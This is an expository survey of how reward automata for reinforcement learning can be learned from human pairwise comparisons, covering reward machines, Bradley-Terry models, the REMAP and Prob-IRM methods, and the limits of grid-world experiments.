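# Whether reward automata learned from human preferences can scale beyond toy domains

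## Reward automata and how comparisons teach them

A reward automaton is a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and assigns a reward, or a rank, to the sequence of events so far. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions, receives a number for each, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. A programmer can write the scoring rule by hand, but it is hard to get right for a complicated task. Researchers can instead learn the rule by asking people which of two runs is better. Most who do this fit a neural network to the answers. A few infer a reward automaton, because people can read a small automaton but not a network. Nearly all of their results come from small grid-shaped test worlds, and whether the method works on anything larger is an open question.

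### Rewards that depend on the past

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build it from a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for how likely each next state is, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

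$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth move is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ at the start.

The reward function in this definition is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the state that follows. Many ordinary tasks need a non-Markovian reward, which is a function of the whole history of states and actions up to the present. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. Closing the door deserves a reward only if the agent has already opened it and taken something out, and the last step alone may not reveal whether it has.

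A programmer can always fix this by adding memory to the state, such as a flag for "has taken something out". A reward automaton adds this memory as a separate object, with a fixed number of settings and explicit rules for moving between them.

### The coffee task as a machine

The standard example is the coffee task in OfficeWorld, a simulated office floor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes the floor as a 12 by 9 grid on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent must go to a coffee machine and then to the office, and it gets a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because an agent that reaches the office without coffee is on the same square as one that arrives with it.

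The automaton reads propositions, which are named yes-or-no events, rather than positions. The eight propositions in OfficeWorld are coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D. A labelling function maps each step of the agent to the set of propositions true at that step. This set is the label, and the sequence of labels from one run is the trace. The alphabet is the set of all labels the automaton may have to read. Eight propositions allow $2^8 = 256$ labels, but on a map with at most one mark per square only nine occur: the empty label and the eight labels with a single proposition.

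A reward machine, the standard kind of reward automaton in reinforcement learning, then has these parts:

- a finite set of machine states $U$, with a starting state $u_0$ and some final states;
- a transition function, which takes the current machine state and the new label and gives the next machine state;
- a reward function, which says what each transition pays.

Two working states are enough for the coffee task. In $u_0$ the agent has no coffee, and a label containing coffee moves the machine to $u_1$. From $u_1$, a label containing office moves it to the accepting state and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and moves the machine from either working state to a rejecting state, which gives no reward. Any other label leaves the machine in its current state.

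Parac and colleagues work through a run of four moves, in which the agent starts one square to the right of the coffee machine:

| Step | Move | Square | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (4, 6) | empty | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | empty | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | empty | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | office | accepting | 1 |

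The agent stands on square (4, 6) twice. The first time it should move left, towards the coffee, and the second time down, towards the office. An agent that sees only its position can't make both choices reliably. An agent that also sees the machine state can, because the reward is Markovian over pairs of world state and machine state. With 108 squares and two working states, there are 216 pairs, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle.

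Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can express a non-Markovian reward only if the reward sorts histories into classes that a finite set of regular expressions can describe (Toro Icarte and colleagues). Sequences, loops, either-or conditions and "never do this" rules all qualify. Rewards that depend on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a room, do not. A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit, such as five, but it needs extra states to do so.

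Some reward automata attach their output to states and others to transitions. The difference matters little, because a standard conversion turns one form into the other. Some also output ranks (this outcome is better than that one) instead of the numbers that a reward machine outputs.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can usually say which of two runs is better, even when they could only guess at a score for either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgements into a reward function. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and recorded which clip each person preferred, or that the two were equally good. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward $\hat r$ from an observation and an action.

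The link between the network and the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for a noisy chooser. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and call the totals $G_1$ and $G_2$. The model says that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Some versions, such as the one in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), divide the difference by a temperature $\beta$. The person picks the worse run often when the temperature is high and almost never when it is near zero.

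Fitting the network means adjusting its weights until the formula assigns high probability to the answers people gave. The cross-entropy loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is about 0.1 for an answer assigned 90% and about 2.3 for one assigned 10%, so a confident wrong prediction has a large effect on the weights, though no single answer can rule out a reward function. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the Bradley-Terry formula with cross-entropy loss as the standard framework for learning a reward from preferences.

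If this kind of reward model scores squares one at a time and adds up the scores, it can't account for the order of the visits, which matters in the coffee task. A run from the coffee machine to the office and the same run backwards cover the same squares, so they get the same total, and the formula has to predict 50% whatever the person says. Christiano and colleagues knew of the general problem and suggested recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The neural approach can therefore represent history too, but its memory is a vector of numbers that nobody can read as "has coffee".

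### An exact ranking in place of a noisy chooser

Methods that infer an automaton usually start from a stricter assumption about the answers. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023), Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri present REMAP, an algorithm that learns a reward automaton from comparisons of traces. They assume that the teacher, the person or program answering the questions, has a fixed total preorder over all possible traces and reports it without error. A total preorder is a ranking that allows ties, in which any two traces are comparable, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In their experiments, the teacher was a program with access to the true automaton.

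Here each answer is a constraint that the automaton must satisfy, rather than evidence as it is under Bradley-Terry. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and, after a lapse of attention, C to A, a neural reward model trained on these answers has a slightly higher loss. No automaton of any size satisfies all three answers, so Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a solution only if the teacher is consistent. They leave inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

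Error-free answers also don't show how much better one run is than another. A teacher that always picks the better run makes the same choices whether that run is worth twice as much or a hundred times as much. Noisy choices reveal some of this difference, because people make more mistakes when two runs are close in value. An automaton inferred only from exact comparisons can therefore only rank runs, and the numerical rewards that reinforcement learning needs must come from another source.

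The automaton work has a richer account of preference in one respect. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) lets the teacher say that two outcomes are incomparable. In its example, a supervisor compares runs of a robot bee that pollinates a garden. The supervisor likes best the runs that start with tulips and go on to another flower, and likes least those that pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. In between are runs with tulips alone and runs with two kinds of flower that start with daisies or orchids, which the supervisor does not rank against each other. The automaton records that they are incomparable. Bradley-Terry can't represent this, because any two totals are either equal or one is higher, and Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that people said they couldn't compare. But Rahmani and Fu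 also assume that the comparisons come from a true automaton, so they don't allow for mistakes by the teacher.

### What the explicit machine promises

Supporters of explicit reward models make three claims for them, and the evidence behind each is of a different kind.

One advantage of a reward automaton is that people can inspect it. Bewley and colleagues argue that when the reward model is a neural network, people can't interpret even the agent's objective, which makes it very hard to explain the agent's behaviour or verify that it matches what anyone wanted. They replaced the network with a decision tree of about 20 leaves, learned from comparisons, and found it broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft handling. This is encouraging for readable reward models in general, but it doesn't carry over directly to automata, because a decision tree of this sort scores one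 moment at a time and has no memory.

A stronger claim is that people can audit the task's structure, which means checking that a property holds for every possible trace, whereas inspection only means reading the machine. An audit is feasible because the machine has finitely many states and transitions. In the coffee machine above, the only rewarded transition leaves $u_1$, and the only way into $u_1$ needs a label that contains coffee, so no trace without coffee can earn the reward. Checking these two transitions proves this for infinitely many traces, which testing a network on samples can't do. However, the proof concerns labels, so if the labelling function outputs a coffee label where there is no coffee, the machine gives the reward anyway.

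Toro Icarte and colleagues found that agents also need fewer steps of experience to learn when the learning algorithm has access to the machine. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has found any coffee. Without the machine, it learns only that going to the office doesn't help it get coffee. With the machine, the algorithm can also compute what the same step would have earned in state $u_1$, so the agent learns the route to the office before it needs it. Camacho and colleagues report similar savings with a version of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, adapted to reward machines. In both cases the researchers supplied the machine or derived it from a written specification, and the savings were in the agent's experience. Neither result is evidence about whether an automaton needs fewer answers from people than a network does.

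### Why the evidence so far is thin

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 small tasks, four in OfficeWorld and ten in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Recent work on inferring reward machines from other kinds of data has often used similarly small domains. For example, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) demonstrates its method on several grid worlds. Neural reward models have worked at a much larger scale since at least 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained them on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

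People also choose the propositions by hand. According to Camacho and colleagues, the programmer has to select the vocabulary and, where necessary, construct the labelling function. This is a large part of the work, because choosing "coffee" and "office" as the events that matter already solves much of the coffee task, and the learner only has to find their order. Shehab and colleagues call specifying a reward machine by hand, including its labelling function, a potentially daunting task. They try to do without given labels by working from raw states and information about a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions).

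The answers in the REMAP experiments also come from a program that looks up the true ranking, so they have none of the errors people make when they get tired, misread a trace or change their minds. Christiano and colleagues tested both a program like this and paid human contractors, which lets readers compare the two, but the REMAP experiments had no human participants.

### What makes a task a toy

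Whether a domain is a "toy" is easy to dispute, so it helps to define the term by quantities, five of which matter most.

The coffee task needs an automaton with four states, counting the accepting and rejecting states. With more states, the learner has to tell apart more stages and branches, and there are many more traces to check. Hsiung and colleagues compared each learned automaton with the true one on about 36,000 sequences for the four OfficeWorld tasks and the first four CraftWorld tasks. For the other six CraftWorld tasks, their test sets contained between 1.4 million and 24.6 million sequences.

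The size of the alphabet doubles with every added proposition. Eight propositions give 256 possible labels, and twenty give more than a million. Far fewer may actually occur, so a fair description of a task states both the number of possible labels and the number that occur.

*Length of the trace.* The coffee run has five labels, and the random sequences Hsiung and colleagues drew for testing also average five. There are 59,049 traces of length five with nine possible labels, and about a trillion with 256. The number of events is what matters here, since a long run in which little happens can have a short trace. Parac and colleagues delete empty labels and immediate repeats before learning, which reduces the coffee run to two labels, coffee and office.

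Most methods assume a labelling function that detects events without error. Parac and colleagues show why this assumption matters with a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Two of the 108 squares have coffee. If the agent visited every square once, the sensor would on average fire correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times, so when it fires, the chance of real coffee is only about 65%. The events worth a transition in a reward automaton are often rare too, so a large share of even an accurate sensor's detections can be false.

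The easiest source of comparisons is a program that knows the true automaton. Another model that judges the runs is harder to use because it can make errors nobody has planned for. A person is harder still, because people are slow, cost money, and may have no fixed ranking of the runs.

A result can be advanced by one of these measures and still be a toy by the others. Parac and colleagues do without a perfect sensor and move beyond grids to continuous environments, but their system learns from whether each run succeeded, failed or stayed unfinished, rather than from comparisons. REMAP does learn from comparisons, but with perfect labels and a perfect teacher.

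## Choosing the task and the events the automaton can see

Before asking for any comparisons, anyone who wants a reward automaton for a real task has to decide whether the task suits an automaton and which propositions the automaton will take as input. Collecting more comparisons can't fix a mistake in either decision.

### Which tasks fit a finite memory

A reward automaton suits a task if someone watching a run could judge it with a short checklist whose number of boxes is fixed before the run starts. The coffee task needs one box, "has coffee". If a warehouse robot must scan each parcel before loading it, the checklist also needs only one box, which the watcher ticks after each scan and clears after each loading.

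Unlimited counting doesn't pass this test. A fixed limit on the count is often good enough in practice. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the agent keeps visiting a square marked A. After each visit, the mark has a 50% chance of changing to B. Once it does, the agent must visit a square marked C exactly as often as it visited A. An automaton that counts only to ten needs about 20 states and fails only if the mark is still A after ten visits, which happens in one run out of 1,024.

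Nesting is much harder to approximate. In another of their tasks, the agent walks through a maze to a treasure and has to return along the same path. Each outward path requires a different way back, so a finite automaton needs a separate state for each one. With four directions, there are up to $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 paths of ten moves.

A pushdown reward machine solves this by adding a stack, a list of symbols that the machine can read and change only at the top. As the agent goes in, the machine adds each move to the stack. As the agent comes back out, the machine removes the top symbol whenever the agent makes the opposite of the move it records. Each transition uses the machine state, the current label and the top symbol to determine the next machine state and the string of symbols that replaces the top one. Four machine states are enough for a path of any length.

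This extra memory makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn what to do for every memory content it can observe. A stack of up to ten directions has 1,398,101 possible contents, while the top symbol alone has five possible values, counting "empty". Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. Agents that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three, and agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. The researchers also tried counting reward automata, an earlier design that uses numeric counters instead of a stack. Two counters can express anything a computer can compute, but the path then becomes one very large number, and agents trained this way learned the task in the smallest maze at best. Varricchione and colleagues wrote all the pushdown machines themselves, so their results cover training agents,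 not inferring such machines from comparisons.

Some tasks depend on a quality that no short list of events captures. Smoothness is one such quality, because every step of a robot arm's movement contributes a little to it. Suppose a sensor grades the jerkiness of each step from 0 to 9 and a run has 100 steps. The total lies between 0 and 900, so an automaton that ranks whole runs by their total needs 901 states. A reward machine that subtracts the grade at each step needs only one state, but it then has no memory and is just a table of penalties.

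Tone is worse, because it's hard to say what the events would be. Two letters can greet the reader, apologise and offer a refund in the same order, yet one can be warm and the other cold. A designer could add a proposition "the tone is warm", but then nearly all of the evaluation happens in the detector for that proposition rather than in the automaton. An automaton is useful for such a task only if the order of events also matters, for instance if the apology must come before the offer.

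### Keeping the alphabet small

If the task passes the test, the designer then has to choose the propositions. Each added proposition doubles the alphabet, which is a reason not to include everything that might matter. A machine written out as a table needs an entry for every pair of machine state and label. With ten working states, eight propositions require 2,560 entries and twenty require about 10.5 million. A larger alphabet can also increase the number of questions a learner has to ask people.

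There are a few ways to limit the growth:

| Propositions | Possible labels | Labels if at most one event occurs per step | Possible "and" formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 6,561 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 13 | 531,441 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | about 3.5 billion |

The simplest way to keep the alphabet small is to allow only one event at a time. Shehab and colleagues define their machines with a labelling function that assigns exactly one proposition to each state of the world, so the alphabet grows by one label per proposition. However, such a machine can miss events that happen together. Parac and colleagues have a task in which the agent visits A, B, C and D in order, on maps where A and B may share a square. A machine that reads full labels can move two stages ahead when it reads A and B together. If the labelling function can output only one of them and outputs B, the machine misses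 the visit to A. The designer can add a new proposition for "A and B", but doing this for every combination brings back the full alphabet.

Another remedy is to put formulas on the transitions. In the machine that Parac and colleagues draw for the coffee task, the transition out of the starting state has the condition "coffee and not office and not decoration". This fixes three of the eight propositions and leaves five free, so one formula covers $2^5 = 32$ labels. With twelve irrelevant propositions added, the same formula covers 131,072 labels. People can therefore read and store a machine over a large alphabet, but learning one is harder. Each proposition can appear in a formula as true, as false or not at all, which gives $3^k$ formulas for $k$ propositions. The learner has to search among these for every pair of machine states, unless the examples or a preference for short formulas rule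 most of them out early.

Some events are thresholds on a number. "The robot is going too fast" is true or false only once somebody has chosen a speed limit, and the designer may not know what limit people have in mind. Symbolic automata avoid this by reading the number itself and putting conditions such as "speed above 1.5" on their transitions. *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn Gaete, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) extends L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher questions, to conditions of this kind. The alphabet is infinite, but the number of questions needed for each condition grows at most linearly with the condition's written length.

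The result is narrow because the conditions in the paper's 2025 preprint apply to a single rational-valued variable, so an automaton could read speed or distance but not both. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) treats infinite alphabets for machines that produce an output on each transition, as reward machines do. Both algorithms refine their guesses using a teacher who can check a whole proposed automaton, so they would need to be adapted before they could learn from people who only compare runs.

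### When an event is missing

A short list of propositions may instead leave out something people care about. Suppose the office floor has a meeting room, but the list has no proposition for being in that room. One run brings the coffee along the corridor, and another brings it through a meeting. A person prefers the corridor, but after empty labels are deleted, both runs have the trace "coffee, office".

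An automaton computes its value $f$ from the trace alone. If $L(h)$ is the trace of run $h$, then

$$L(h_1) = L(h_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(L(h_1)) = f(L(h_2))$$

The person's answer requires $f(L(h_1)) > f(L(h_2))$, which is impossible. Adding states or comparisons doesn't help. Parac and colleagues formally require the labelling function to preserve enough information from the run to determine the reward. A neural reward model that reads the agent's position avoids this problem here, since it can learn a penalty for the meeting room without anyone having named the room.

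The designer can at least see a contradiction like this, show the person the same pair again to rule out a slip, and then look for what differs between the runs. It is worse if the learner finds a false explanation. Suppose the corridor is longer and the traces still contain their empty labels. The two traces then differ in length, and an automaton that counts empty labels can fit the answer by treating slow deliveries as better. Only further comparisons, such as a fast and a slow run along the same corridor, would expose the mistake. Deleting empty labels prevents this error, but the automaton then can't represent a real preference for quick delivery.

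Even when the designer has included the right proposition, the learner may drop it. Parac and colleagues describe a modified building in which the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine. Every successful run contains both events, so a learner that looks for the smallest machine keeps only "office". That machine classifies every possible run in the building correctly, but if somebody opens a second door to the office, it rewards arriving without coffee. Learning from comparisons would lead to the same error, because no pair of runs from the original building could show that coffee matters. Parac and colleagues suggest giving the learner traces that the environment can't produce as negative examples, but someone has to decide how long these traces should be.

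### When the detectors make mistakes

Small error rates in a labelling function add up quickly over a run. If a detector is right on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels a run of 100 steps without any error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a detector is right on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, both traces in a comparison of two 100-step runs are free of errors only about 13% of the time. With eight such detectors, about one run in 3,100 has a perfect trace. For 99% of runs to have a perfect trace, even a single detector would have to be right on 99.99% of steps. Not every error matters, though, since a false "mail" leaves the automaton for the coffee task in the same state.

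In an exact method such as REMAP, a wrong label can produce a constraint that the true automaton violates. Parac and colleagues' system, Prob-IRM, tolerates wrong labels, but it learns from the outcome of each run rather than from comparisons.

Prob-IRM replaces the current machine state by a belief, a probability for each state the machine might be in. Write $b_t(u)$ for the probability of machine state $u$ after step $t$, and $P(\ell)$ for the probability that the new label is $\ell$, given the sensor readings. The update is

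$$b_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u'} \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\, b_t(u')\, \mathbf{1}[\delta(u', \ell) = u]$$

where $\delta$ is the machine's transition function and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the system adds up the probability of every way of arriving in $u$. Take the coffee sensor from the previous section, whose signal means real coffee only 65% of the time. After one signal, the belief is about 0.35 on "no coffee yet" and 0.65 on "has coffee". The agent's neural network gets these numbers along with its observation of the world. It also gets a reward equal to the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure.

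The system also has to learn the machine from uncertain traces. From each run it draws ten possible versions of the trace, flipping a weighted coin for each proposition at each step. It passes them, with the outcome of the run, to ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules that explain examples. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{length of the rules} + \text{penalties of the examples the machine gets wrong}$$

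Ignoring a version of a trace that turns up often carries a high penalty. A version that turns up rarely is probably a sensor error, and ignoring it carries a smaller penalty than adding a rule for it. Prob-IRM starts with a machine that never leaves its first state. As the agent trains, the system compares its final belief for each run with the actual outcome. If the average mismatch is too large, it learns a new machine and restarts the agent's training.

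This works only if the outcomes are reliable. Parac and colleagues assume the outcomes are always correct, and argue that this is reasonable if a supervisor, such as a person, can tell whether the agent has finished. A version for comparisons would have to weigh pairs of uncertain traces and cope with wrong answers.

#### What the tests found

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the system, which ran only on grid worlds. The 2026 version adds WaterWorld, where a ball moves continuously among twelve other moving balls in six colours and has to touch certain colours in order. The OfficeWorld tests used five sets of ten random maps, and the WaterWorld tests used five random starting arrangements.

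The researchers compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. One had a correct machine written by hand. Another, ISA, learned a machine but took every label at face value. The last was a recurrent network, which had to develop its own memory of the run. The results in the main experiments were as follows:

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matches the handwritten machine | good without noise, much worse with it | never succeeds consistently |
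| Coffee and mail, then office | matches the handwritten machine | good without noise, much worse with it | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | succeeds, except for a drop at the highest noise | good without noise, fails with it | fails |
| Red, green, blue | close to the handwritten machine | good without noise, much worse with it | learns much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | matches the handwritten machine | much worse with noise | succeeds, more slowly |
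| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at all noise levels | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

ISA failed on the last task because its search ran out of time, which Parac and colleagues attribute to their training setup giving it many examples at once. The drop on the A-to-D task came from one particularly difficult set of maps. Overall, the results are good evidence that a learner can allow for wrong labels and still find a useful machine, and that the idea isn't confined to grids.

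However, the noise was milder than it sounds. Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that a reported event is real. On the example map, a coffee sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps to reach 80% confidence. The sensor that is right on 99% of steps has a confidence of 65%, lower than any tested in the main experiments. Those experiments also added noise only to the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find.

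In a separate test on the coffee task, with noise in all three relevant sensors, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of falsely detecting coffee and then the office built up until the system wrongly treated the run as over. The machine that Prob-IRM learned moved towards its accepting state more slowly. This helps the agent but complicates the case for readable machines, because a person reading a machine adapted to faulty sensors sees a mixture of the task and the sensor errors.

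Longer tasks were the clearest obstacle. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without errors shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, so the learner has too few clean examples. The search also took longer with imperfect sensors. On the A-to-D task, ILASP used about 0.2% of the total running time with perfect sensors, but 27% on average and 75% in the worst case at 80% confidence.

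Parac and colleagues also acknowledge that their update treats repeated sensor readings as new evidence. If the agent stands still on a square where the coffee sensor fires, the belief in "has coffee" climbs from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 although nothing has happened. They saw little practical harm from this in their experiments. The learner can also switch back and forth between two machines forever, because ignoring some examples sometimes scores better than explaining them. Each switch needs exponentially more runs than the last, so they consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

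### Getting the events without naming them by hand

Prob-IRM still needs a person to list the propositions and provide a sensor for each. Shehab and colleagues try to infer both the labels and the machine from behaviour. Their method starts from an expert's history policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of world states. If the expert acts differently on the same square after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each, since nothing else could explain the difference. Each such pair of histories is a constraint. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for a labelling and a machine that fit all the constraints.

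The tests used a 4-by-4 grid and two tasks. In one, a robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. In the other, it patrols four rooms in order. The method grouped the squares correctly and found the right machine for both tasks. In theory, it may need histories as long as $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For 16 squares and four machine states, this is 256 steps, though nine were enough in the experiments.

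On the patrol task, even nine steps produced 414 million constraints, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues added a procedure that looks for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines split evenly, and collects the expert's behaviour only for those pairs. This cut the constraints to 292,000 and the running time from about two hours to one, but the grid had only 16 squares.

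The labels this method produces have no names. The solver returns groups of squares, and a person has to identify what each group represents, such as the pickup point. This is easy with 16 squares but would be much harder with camera images. The method also needs a finite list of world states and an expert whose behaviour is known after every relevant history, which is much more information than a set of comparisons provides. Shehab and colleagues call it a foundational step rather than a complete practical solution.

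Another approach is to train the detectors. In a neural reward machine, a neural network replaces the hand-programmed labelling function, turning an image or a sensor reading into a probability for each proposition. The machine can then be no better than the network's labels. In a small test, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task and used them in place of the simulated sensors. The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. These detectors limited performance even though the task's machine has only four states. The handwritten machine fell short of the best performance when using them, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse.

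A language model can also suggest what the events should mean. ARM-FM has a foundation model write a whole reward machine together with its detectors. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only for first drafts of what its concepts mean, which training then corrects. These concepts are spatial relations in three Atari games, and the right meaning depends on the game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder, whereas in Seaquest "left of the diver" applies at any depth.

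For each relation, such as "left", the language model writes a short function that takes the relative position of two objects and returns true or false. A small neural network then learns its own version of the relation while the agent plays. Training rewards the network for a high game score and for agreeing with the language model's code across a grid of positions. The weight on agreement can shrink during training so that experience in the game counts for more later. If the weight is too high, the network just copies a generic idea of "left", but if it is too low, the network may learn a meaning that no person would recognise, or even swap left and right, because the game score alone doesn't determine what the words mean.

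Shindo and colleagues report that agents with these learned concepts matched or outperformed agents with handwritten ones in a simplified version of the games. In the full games, there was a trade-off between scoring points and completing the intended goals. Atari is considerably more complex than a 4 by 4 grid, but the system read the positions of objects from the game's internal memory instead of finding them on the screen, and the language model supplied the list of relations and the rules that used them.

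GRAIL builds rules for choosing actions, not a reward automaton, and it refines its concepts with a known game score. Someone who learns a reward from comparisons has no such score, so people's answers would have to determine both what the propositions mean and how the automaton uses them. An error in one could then hide an error in the other. For instance, if people dislike runs through the meeting room, the learner could stretch "decoration" to include the meeting room. The automaton would then fit every answer, but the label "decoration" would mislead anyone who read it.

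## Inferring the automaton from comparison answers

Once the designer has chosen the propositions, the learner can request comparisons one at a time or use an existing set. Requesting them lets it choose the most informative pairs of traces, so it wastes few answers. But this requires a teacher who stays available throughout and can judge strange traces, such as one in which the agent picks up coffee, enters the office and breaks a decoration in a single step. An existing set can come from ordinary runs, but it may lack the pair needed to resolve a remaining uncertainty about the automaton.

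### How REMAP asks its questions

REMAP is a variant of L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. An L\* learner puts two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it asks for the value of a single trace, such as whether the trace is a success or a failure. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is right or returns a counterexample, a trace that the automaton gets wrong.

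L\* keeps the values in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a trace and each column for an ending, and the cell where they meet holds the value of the whole trace. If adding the same ending to two beginnings produces traces with different values, the beginnings must lead to different states of the automaton. Until L\* finds such an ending, it treats them as leading to the same state. Each distinct row therefore becomes one state.

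A comparison doesn't supply a value to write in a cell. Hsiung and colleagues therefore put an unknown in each cell, and REMAP works out from the answers which unknowns are equal and which are larger. It goes through these steps:

1. *Fill the table.* REMAP creates an unknown for every new trace and sorts the new traces from worst to best. It uses quicksort, a standard sorting method, and asks the teacher for a comparison wherever a sorting program would compare two numbers. It then merges the new traces into the order it already has.
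2. *Merge equal unknowns.* When the teacher calls two traces equal, REMAP replaces their unknowns with a single one. This leaves at most as many unknowns as there are possible outputs.
3. *Check that the table is consistent.* If two beginnings have the same row, they must still have the same row after any one further label. Otherwise they can't be one state, and REMAP adds a column for the ending that separates them.
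4. *Check that the table is closed.* Every beginning plus one further label must lead to a row that already counts as a state. Otherwise REMAP adds that longer beginning as a new state.
5. *Fill in the values.* A constraint solver gives each unknown one of the allowed outputs in a way that respects the order.
6. *Ask whether the automaton is right.* If the teacher returns a counterexample, REMAP adds it and all its beginnings to the table and starts again.

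Whenever a check adds a row or a column, REMAP goes back to the first step to fill the new cells.

### A two-letter example

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate the method with an alphabet of two letters, a and b. A trace has value 1 if it consists of any number of a's followed by a single b, and value 0 otherwise. If a means "wait" and b means "ring the bell", a trace has value 1 when it ends with the first ring.

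REMAP starts with the empty trace and the traces a and b. The teacher ranks the empty trace and a equally and b higher. The first two therefore share an unknown $x$, and b has an unknown $y$ with $y > x$. No state has the row $y$ yet, so the table isn't closed. REMAP makes b a second state and queries the teacher about ba and bb, which the teacher ranks equal to the empty trace.

The table is now closed and consistent. Since the only allowed outputs are 0 and 1, the solver must set $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. The resulting automaton has one state for "just rung" and a starting state for everything else, and either letter leads from "just rung" back to the starting state. The starting state keeps no record of the earlier ring, so the automaton gives value 1 to bab (ring, wait, ring). The teacher returns bab as a counterexample, with its correct value, 0.

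REMAP adds b, ba and bab as beginnings. The empty trace and ba now have the same row, $x$, but a further b turns one into $y$ and leaves the other at $x$. The table is inconsistent, so REMAP adds a column for the ending b:

| Beginning | Nothing added | b added | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | $x$ | $y$ | not rung yet |
| a | $x$ | $y$ | not rung yet |
| b | $y$ | $x$ | rung once, just now |
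| ba | $x$ | $x$ | spoiled |
| bb | $x$ | $x$ | spoiled |
| baa, bab, baba, babb | $x$ | $x$ | spoiled |

The table has three different rows, so the automaton has three states. Waiting keeps it in its starting state, the first ring moves it to the second, and anything after that moves it to "spoiled" for good. The teacher accepts this automaton. The process took two equivalence queries and a table of 14 different traces.

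### What the guarantee requires

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops and returns the smallest correct automaton if the teacher's comparisons are consistent and its answers to equivalence queries are exact. The automaton is the smallest because REMAP assigns two beginnings to separate states only when some ending gives them different values, and any correct automaton has to separate such beginnings.

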